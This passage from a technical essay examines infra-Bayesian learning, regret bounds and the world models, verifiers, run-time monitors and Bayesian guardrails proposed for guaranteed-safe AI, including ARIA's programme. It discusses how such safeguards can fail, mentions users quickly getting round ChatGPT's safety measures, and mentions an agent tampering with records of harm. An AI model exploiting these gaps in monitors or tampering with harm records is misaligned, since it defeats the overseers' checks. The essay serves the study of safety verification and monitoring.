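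The theorem depends on how one measures distance between distributions. In the example with repeated observations, a first disagreement k steps ahead counts 2⁻ᵏ as much as one about the next observation. The forecasts become reliable for any fixed number of steps ahead, but not for the whole future at once.

The procedure resembles defensive forecasting, as Kosoy notes, but here the gamblers supply bets worth defending against. She took the method from logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. According to *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), her work shows that the method is also useful outside logic.

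The procedure also tests the hypotheses, because each gambler's account records how well her set has done against the current forecasts. Suppose the real chance of a drop is 0.30. The gambler for "0.10 to 0.20" sells tickets, which pulls the forecast below 0.30, and she loses on average at those prices. As her losses approach the cap, her bets shrink and she has less influence on the forecast.

However, a gambler keeping her money does not show that her hypothesis is true. The gambler for the vacuous hypothesis never bets, because every forecast satisfies it. A gambler with a false hypothesis also keeps her money if the forecasts always lie in her set. If one even bit in a thousand is a 1, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is false, and the theorem guarantees nothing for its gambler. A modeller who expects occasional faults should instead hypothesise that each even bit has at least a 0.99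 chance of being 0. The theorem also gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

### Choosing actions, with a bound on the regret

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) does give such limits, for a learner that also acts. One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects it moves, but people's behaviour needs a set of distributions, since people may react to the robot's earlier actions. Appel and Kosoy's funders include ARIA, the British research agency that also funds work on guaranteed-safe AI.

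In each round, the learner picks an action, sees an outcome and earns a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns each action a convex set of outcome distributions. Nature, again the adversary, can pick any distribution in the set, knowing everything that has happened so far. This extends the moving reading of an interval to actions.

Suppose the robot can take either of two aisles. A true model puts its chance of delivering the parcel between 0.80 and 0.90 in the left aisle, and between 0.70 and 0.95 in the right. The left aisle has the better worst case, 0.80, so the learner's *regret* after T runs is 0.80T minus its expected number of deliveries. If the list also contains a true model in which the right aisle delivers at least 90 per cent of parcels, the learner's delivery rate has to approach at least 0.90. The learner doesn't have to match the best choice in hindsight. Earlier work had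 shown that in some models, regret measured that way grows exponentially with the length of the task.

The bound on regret has the form

regret ≤ 2T·D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

- β limits the total error of the learner's estimates, measured as their distance from the true model's sets.
- α limits the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward.
- D(ε) is the *decision-estimation coefficient*. Roughly, it is the most reward per round that the learner can lose because some models are too close to its estimate to tell apart.
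- δ is the accepted chance that one of the limits on the estimates fails.

For a list of 100 models, with D(ε) = ε and δ = 1/√T, the average shortfall per round is at most about 0.13 after 10,000 rounds and 0.014 after a million.

The estimates come from another prediction market, with one bettor for each model and a fixed total wealth. For example, two bettors might start with equal wealth, one for the model "0.10 to 0.20" and one for "0.30 to 0.40". The market's estimate of the chance of a drop is then about 0.25. A drop moves about 10 per cent of the first bettor's wealth to the second, and a safe run moves about 3 per cent the other way. If the robot drops 15 of the next 100 parcels, the second bettor's share of the wealth falls from a half to about a tenth.

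The market also needs a pessimist, who profits whenever the forecast reward is too high. Appel and Kosoy explain why with a true model in which an action earns at least 0.7. If the action actually earns 0.8 and the estimates stay at 0.9, they satisfy the model but still mislead the learner.

This algorithm explicitly rejects a model once the estimates' total distance from it exceeds β, which is ln(2N/δ) for a list of N models. With 100 models and a δ of 0.05, β is about 8.3, and the algorithm keeps any given true model with probability at least 0.95. The test is slow. If the real chance of a drop is 0.20 and the estimates have settled there, the algorithm takes about 1,230 runs to reject the model "0.30 to 0.40". A Sceptic who bet against that model as if the chance were 0.20, and corrected for testing 100 models, would typically need about 300. The algorithm also counts errors only for actions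 the learner is likely to take, so a model can be badly wrong about an aisle the robot avoids and still stay on the list.

For robust Markov decision processes, in which nature picks each transition from a set, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that grows roughly as H√(S³AT), with H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is eventually smaller, but only after about S⁷A episodes, or 40 million with 10 states and 4 actions. This estimate adjusts for a difference in how the two papers scale rewards and ignores constants and logarithms.

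### Keeping to a plan after an update

An infra-Bayesian agent with one credal set chooses the action with the best worst case in that set. If it has several sets and a prior over them, it chooses the action with the best average of the sets' worst cases, weighted by the prior. When the agent learns something, conditioning every distribution in a set can make it abandon a good plan. In the umbrella example with two countries, it abandons the plan of carrying an umbrella only on cloudy days.

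Appel and Kosoy therefore attach two numbers to each distribution, and call the result an *a-measure*. The first is a weight, the probability that the distribution gave to what has happened. The second is a constant, the value the plan would have earned or lost in the cases that did not happen. On a sunny morning, country A has a weight of 0.60 and a constant of 0.002, the expected loss on cloudy days. Country B has 0.10 and 0.0135. The total losses are then:

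| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 0.60 × 0.045 + 0.002 = 0.029 | 0.10 × 0.135 + 0.0135 = 0.027 |
| Take the umbrella | 0.60 × 0.095 + 0.002 = 0.059 | 0.10 × 0.085 + 0.0135 = 0.022 |

Leaving the umbrella has the smaller worst case, so the user keeps to the plan.

### The 2026 experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. They began by checking the code on four simple two-armed bandits (repeated choices between two uncertain payoffs). With a single a-measure, the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian one, and the two agents' results matched.

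The next task had two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change at every step. The chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its worst possible regret is 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first. The Bayesian agents did worse only if their priors favoured the first arm, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have led to the second. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't minimise worst-case regret, since an agent that pulled the second arm with probability 5/8 and the first otherwise would have a worst case of about 0.19 per pull.

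Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box with 10 only if it predicts that the agent will not take a second box, which contains 1. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. The agent started with the payoffs and the accuracy, so this test did not involve learning.

The most informative task was a two-armed bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm could also give a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent had a prior for it. The Bayesian agents either took the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

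| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| | Greedy, prior 0.99 | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| | Thompson, prior 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| | Greedy, prior 0.01 | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| | Thompson, prior 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| | Greedy, prior 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
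| | Thompson, prior 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. It did much worse when nearly all worlds were safe. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. At those odds, a greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm has the higher reward will avoid the trapped arm unless it assigns a probability below 4 per cent to a risky world. The Bayesian agents therefore failed because their prior was extreme, and a moderate prior would have prevented the failures.

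These tasks are too limited to support the paper's title. Infra-Bayesian theory addresses learning when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses. The trap experiment doesn't test this, because the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses included the risky world from the start. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent can handle only small sets of hypotheses, works only on problems where the state doesn't change, and still has regret that grows in proportion to time.

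### Caution and computing cost

In the safe worlds, planning for the worst case made the agent give up 0.4 per pull on almost every pull. No run of good luck would have changed its choice, because a risky world can look safe for a long time. In the discussion thread *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a defender answers that the worst case reflects the wish to prove lower bounds on how well an agent will do. That is a good reason for a verifier, who needs such bounds, but a weaker one for a company that wants a robot to do well on ordinary days, since two policies with the same worst case can perform very differently in other cases.

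Caution does protect an agent from opponents that predict it. In an example by Gelb, a powerful agent called Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A right answer wins 1.10 and a wrong one loses 1. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to his answers will bet. But Omega picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. He has both answers right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 0.475 per round. An infra-Bayesian who allows for any choice by Omega refuses to bet. If she can answer by tossing a coin that Omega cannot predict, she will be right half the time whichever question Omega asks, and will gain an average of 0.05 per round.

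Computation is a more serious obstacle for now. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster relies on a proof that suitable forecasts exist, but the proof gives no practical way to find them. An informal note, *on the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, suggests smoothing the distance that the gamblers use, because its sharp corners hinder ordinary optimisation. Appel and Kosoy's market is computable when the lists of models and outcomes are finite, but their learning algorithm is inefficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows only as √T.

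The regret bounds also assume that every round or episode starts afresh, so they may not apply when an early mistake has lasting effects. If a household robot floods the kitchen in its first week, its average regret over ten thousand weeks may still be small, but its owner will probably stop using it long before then.

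## World models in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

A regret bound allows a robot to make serious mistakes while it learns. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want a limit on harm set before the robot starts work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes these proposals as combining a world model with a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which proves or at least estimates how well the system meets the specification if the model is right.

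Dalrymple and colleagues don't think that testing an AI system's behaviour is enough, because testers can always miss something. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day.

In the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the world model takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, which can be a credal set or a single distribution. The specification gives each pair of controller and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest chance of an accident. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range. The definition doesn't mention data, so a system verified against a false world model would also qualify.

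### What the world model has to cover

Under the informal definition, the world model should also cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, *overapproximate* them. A model overapproximates a system if it allows everything the system might do, and perhaps more. For a credal set, this amounts to validity. The verifier checks the worst case in the set, so the real system can't do worse than the proven bound.

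People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest representing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check every combination. In the warehouse, the set could include every pattern in which the worker might step into the robot's path. The chance of a drop would then be 0.10 to 0.20 on each run, as before.

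They rank world models by how much safety each type would provide if engineers could build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which engineers can check against models written by people |
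| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Engineers can mix the levels, for example by modeling the robot's sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

The ranking depends on how people built and checked a model, not on how well it predicted new data. A Sceptic can bet against a Level 1 simulator as easily as against a Level 3 model, as long as she gets the probabilities before each run. At Level 5 she has nothing to bet against, because a proof that holds in every possible world relies only on the vacuous forecast. Few useful claims about a warehouse would hold in every possible world.

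### Before the proof, after it and during operation

Before the proof, a tester can compare the model with runs its makers haven't used. Whether the model passes depends on who has the burden of proof. The specification allows 250 expected drops in 1,000 runs, so the verifier needs an upper limit of at most 0.25 on the chance of a drop. If the tester has 100 new runs and rejects a limit of 0.25 only when the data refute it at the 5 per cent level, she will accept it with up to 32 drops. If she accepts it only when the data support it with 95 per cent confidence, the most she can allow is 17. If the real chance of a drop is 0.30, the model will pass under the first rule about 71 per cent of the time and almost never under the second. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have the burden of showing that a high-risk system is safe, which favours the second rule.

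After the proof, the tester knows which controller the company will use. She needs new runs with that controller, because a planner tends to choose actions whose risks the model underestimates. Suppose the robot can use any of 20 aisles and has a 0.20 chance of dropping a parcel in each. If the engineers have 100 runs from each aisle, the aisle with the fewest drops will have a drop frequency of about 0.13 on average. A planner that uses these frequencies will choose that aisle, but the robot will still drop about 20 per cent of its parcels there.

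During operation, engineers can watch for signs that the world model is inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the AI system if such signs appear. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they also want a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. In their example of an autonomous vehicle, the backup has a more limited specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The weaker assumptions are important because if the main model is wrong, a backup verified against it might fail too.

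The alarm could go off when a Sceptic's capital reaches 20, which gives a valid model at most a 5 per cent chance of ever triggering it. But if she stakes an eighth of her capital on each run, as before, a robot that drops 30 per cent of its parcels will have dropped about 32 by then. A company might accept that delay when the failures are dropped parcels, but not when they are injuries.

### An error rate for the world model

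Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote how a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose we have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system meets its specification over n steps. The system should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001 and n is 1,000, this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, which leaves almost a one in ten chance that the proof won't apply to all 1,000 steps.

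They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period and requiring a new verification before the next one. For a period of 100 steps, the formula gives 0.990. Over ten such periods in a row, the figure is 0.905 again, unless the engineers find and correct errors between periods.

The footnote doesn't explain where the figure for ε would come from. The easiest case is a model that rules out some outcomes, such as the robot moving more than two metres in a second, because engineers can count errors, meaning outcomes that the model ruled out. To support an ε of 0.0001 with 95 per cent confidence, they need about 30,000 independent steps without an error, or 30 journeys of 1,000 steps. But 30 error-free journeys directly support a 0.905 chance, at the same confidence, that the next one will be error-free, so the formula adds nothing for journeys of this kind. It helps only if the engineers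 can apply the error rate to other journeys, and for that they need grounds to think that errors are equally rare there.

Such a small ε is much harder to support when the error lies in a probability. Suppose the model's upper limit on the chance of a drop is 0.20 and the real chance is 0.2001, so we can treat the difference, 0.0001, as ε. If the real robot and an imaginary one with a chance of 0.20 use the same random numbers, they behave differently on only one run in ten thousand on average. But no single run shows that the limit is wrong. The engineers would need about 43 million runs to get a 95 per cent upper limit only 0.0001 above an observed frequency near 0.20.

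An expert could also supply ε from judgement. The 0.905 would then reflect her confidence in the model and be only as reliable as her judgement.

### ARIA's programme

The British research agency ARIA is trying to build modelling and verification tools of this kind. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million and includes 22 theory projects. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's actions against a formal model of the world. He wanted a modelling language that handles Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad", meaning a single mathematical structure for combining uncertain steps. He included Knightian uncertainty because, in his view, some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, not even a uniform one.

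In its April 2024 *Safeguarded AI* call for theory projects, ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year. It asked for descriptions that define classes of probabilistic models, with a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every model in the class. It described credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining probability with nondeterminism. Its technical wish list includes many types of model, ways to join them and several kinds of proof, but no method for comparing a model with data.

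One of the funded projects concerns supermartingale certificates, which use the same mathematics as a Sceptic's account but for a different purpose. They help prove what will happen if the model is right, but they aren't evidence that it is.

ARIA (2025) also planned to grant one organisation £18 million for the programme's machine-learning research, which included adapting AI systems to write world models and verify plans against them. ARIA later cancelled the grant. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway.

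Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, reports in the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million has gone to the programme's tools instead. She keeps the aim of a framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and also wants to extend formal verification to models with imprecise probabilities. The first applications will be in cybersecurity.

Both theses include run-time checks of whether incoming observations are consistent with the model. Dalrymple wanted these checks to focus on the claims used in the safety proof. If the model rules an outcome out, observing that outcome is clearly inconsistent with it. But a probabilistic model gives nearly every outcome some probability. If the chance of a drop is 0.20, even 100 drops in 100 runs are possible. Somebody therefore has to decide how improbable the observations must be before the system raises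 an alarm. A monitor that receives 1,000 observations a day and flags the least probable 1 per cent will raise about ten alarms a day even if the model is perfect.

Neither thesis specifies a statistical test for this decision, nor does the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues or ARIA's theory call. The original thesis proposes human audits of the models and "evaluation suites" for their predictions, but no rule for rejecting a model. A betting test, which a monitor can check after every observation, would be a natural candidate.

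The lack of a statistical test matters less in cybersecurity. A proof that a program is secure typically covers every input the model allows, so one successful attack using any of those inputs refutes the claim without anyone having to estimate a frequency. A statistical test would be more important for power grids and supply chains, which Ammann hopes to work on later.

### One in a million

Suppose a world model puts the chance of a catastrophe at no more than one in a million per run, but a Sceptic suspects it is really one in ten thousand. She starts with a capital of 1 and bets about 0.01 per cent of her capital on a catastrophe before each run. A catastrophe multiplies her capital by 100, while a safe run reduces it by about 0.01 per cent. If there is one catastrophe in the first 1,000 runs, she ends them with just over 90 and rejects the model. By Ville's inequality, her capital would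 reach 90 with probability at most 1/90 if the model were right.

With this stake, the Sceptic can reject the model after a single catastrophe if it happens within about the first 16,000 runs. If the real chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 per run, the probability of that is about 80 per cent. If the real chance is one in 100,000, still ten times the model's limit, the first catastrophe will typically take about 69,000 runs. By then she will have lost so much that even after the payout she will have only about 0.11.

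Supporting the limit takes much longer, because the engineers need about three million independent runs without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of one is at most one in a million per run. At 100 runs a day, this would take one robot 82 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do it in a month, but only if their risks are independent and their software and surroundings don't change. Even a robot with a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per run would fail this test 26 per cent of the time. A test that allows one catastrophe would need about 4.7 million runs.

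The data may also neither refute nor support the limit. After 100,000 runs without a catastrophe, the engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of one is at most about 30 in a million per run. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which a vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The evidence for this is weak, since a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would complete the million miles without a failure 37 per cent of the time.

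Engineers can sometimes get a stronger limit by understanding how accidents happen. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that fail independently. If each fails at most once in 1,000 runs, both fail together at most once in a million. Engineers can support each limit with about 3,000 runs, but these tests provide little evidence of independence. If a power cut disables both components once in 10,000 runs, the combined failure rate is about 100 times the calculated one. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 runs will include no power cut.

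A run-time monitor can also use warning signs, such as near misses, instead of waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose the model allows a near miss in at most one of every 1,000 runs, and a catastrophe in at most one of every 1,000 near misses. If near misses are in fact ten times more common than the model allows, a Sceptic can soon detect this, but she will still have very little evidence about how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe.

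### A limit on harm from a Bayesian posterior

In the proposals so far, people write the set of distributions, perhaps with help from AI. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a set from data instead. Its learner starts with a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for all the observations and for harm. The learner assigns each theory a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. A guardrail uses the results to decide whether to allow an action.

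The true theory must be on the list and have a positive prior. Suppose its prior is 1/3. The reciprocal of its probability then starts at 3 and, as Bengio and colleagues show, is a supermartingale, so it isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever growing twentyfold, so there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the true theory's probability never falls below 1/60, a twentieth of its prior.

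The guardrail uses this fact to keep a shortlist:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable, given the data so far.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Find the highest chance of harm that any theory on the shortlist gives to the proposed action.
4. Reject the action if this chance is above the permitted limit.

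In the example, if α is below 1/60, the true theory stays on the shortlist permanently with probability at least 95 per cent. While it is there, the highest probability of harm under any theory on the shortlist is at least as high as the true probability. This maximum is an upper probability over a set of distributions, as in a credal model, but the set changes with the data.

Suppose the chance of a drop is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 under the three theories, which have equal priors. After 15 drops in 100 runs, the theories' posterior probabilities are about 0.40, 0.59 and 0.003. With an α of 0.016, the third theory is excluded from the shortlist and the guardrail uses 0.20. A weighted average of all three theories would give 0.16. If the company's risk limit is 0.18, the guardrail blocks a parcel that would have been allowed using the average. Bengio and colleagues also derive a simpler bound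 that doesn't need the shortlist, but here it is 7.1, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The method can fail if the true theory isn't on the list. If the real chance of a drop is 0.24, the learner will eventually settle on 0.20, the closest of the three in relative entropy, and the guardrail will underestimate the risk. The company could list 100 theories instead of three, but each would have a prior of only 0.01 if equally probable. The guardrail would need an α below 0.0005 for the same guarantee, which would make it more cautious.

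Unlike the parcel interval, a theory on this list must also give the right probabilities for when the worker steps into the aisle. Bengio and colleagues list partial theories as an open problem, and infra-Bayesian learning is one attempt to use them.

In the simulation used to test the guardrail, an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times per episode. The rewards depended on ten unknown yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 theories with equal priors. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the agent "died" and the episode ended, which represented a conflict between profit and safety. Each setting was run for 10,000 episodes.

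With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. A 95 per cent guarantee would require an α in this range, below about 0.00005. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average over all the theories.

Limiting the risk of each action can still leave the overall risk high. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent that takes 25 actions per episode, each with a 0.1 chance of death, will die in about 93 per cent of episodes.

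### Unmodelled effects

Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues mention these attacks and suggest extending the proofs down to the processors and sensors. This would fix one omission in a world model, but the model may have others that nobody has noticed. Comparing the model with data can reveal them only if someone records the relevant effects. For example, a tester who records only how many parcels a robot drops can't find out whether it is damaging the floor.

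A more general objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will be weaker if the model is less reliable. This reply is sound, but someone still has to estimate how unreliable the model is, and the figure for ε showed how hard that can be.
- If an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This is less convincing. Such a system needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while a verifier needs limits on everything the system might do. People may also be unable to understand or check the system's own model.
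- Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the strongest of the three replies, since regulators and other outsiders can then challenge the assumptions.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that developers design most existing world models for prediction or planning. These models often don't include uncertainty bounds or operating assumptions, so engineers would have to add them before a tester could check them.

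### Sets too wide to permit action

If a set of distributions covers everything people might do, a verifier may be unable to prove that even one useful action is safe. How much this matters depends on the specification. For example, the parcel model allows any behaviour by the worker, but the verifier can still prove that the robot meets its limit on drops.

Collisions could be a harder case. Suppose the robot hits one in every 500 people who step in front of it. If the model allows people to step out on every run, the upper limit on the chance of a collision is 0.002 per run, so the robot fails a specification that allows only 0.001. If people really step out on one run in 20, the true chance is just 0.0001. The modeller could add the assumption that, whatever has happened before, the chance of someone stepping out on the next run is at most one in four. This lowers the upper limit to 0.0005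 and makes the proof possible. It also gives a Sceptic a frequent and usually harmless event to bet on.

Dalrymple also narrows the problem. One of his example specifications counts an injury only if it would not have happened had the AI system done nothing. For early demonstrations, he prefers applications that scientists broadly understand and that are predictable in principle. These choices make a proof more feasible, but they exclude some of the open-ended settings in which people worry most about AI. Bengio and colleagues treat excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

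### Data only from visited situations

Suppose the robot has never used a certain ramp. Two theories make the same predictions everywhere else, but one puts the robot's chance of falling on the ramp at 0.01 and the other at 0.50. Runs elsewhere don't change the relative probability of the two theories. If both are on the shortlist, the guardrail will keep the robot off the ramp, so the robot will never learn which is right. If a mentor took the robot up the ramp 20 times without a fall, the odds of the 0.50 theory relative to the other would drop by a factor of about 850,000.

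A credal model written by engineers doesn't automatically have this caution. They might give the ramp a narrow interval without any data, and the model could still pass every test on the robot's usual routes. A tester should therefore record which intervals she has tested, and the verifier could treat the others as vacuous until somebody collects data.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with records of harm. One theory may predict actual harm and another only *recorded* harm. They make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no data can distinguish them until the recording first fails. With a small enough α, both will probably stay on the shortlist until then. If the theory of actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can reject an action that is likely to tamper with them, even though nobody has seen such tampering before.

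Data from familiar situations can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. They argue that we should expect such changes, partly because powerful AI will create new situations. They see this as a reason to use a world model instead of relying on tests alone. But the proof has the same weakness if engineers learn the model of human drivers from old data. They would need to make the model allow for more aggressive driving from the start or keep testing it on new traffic.
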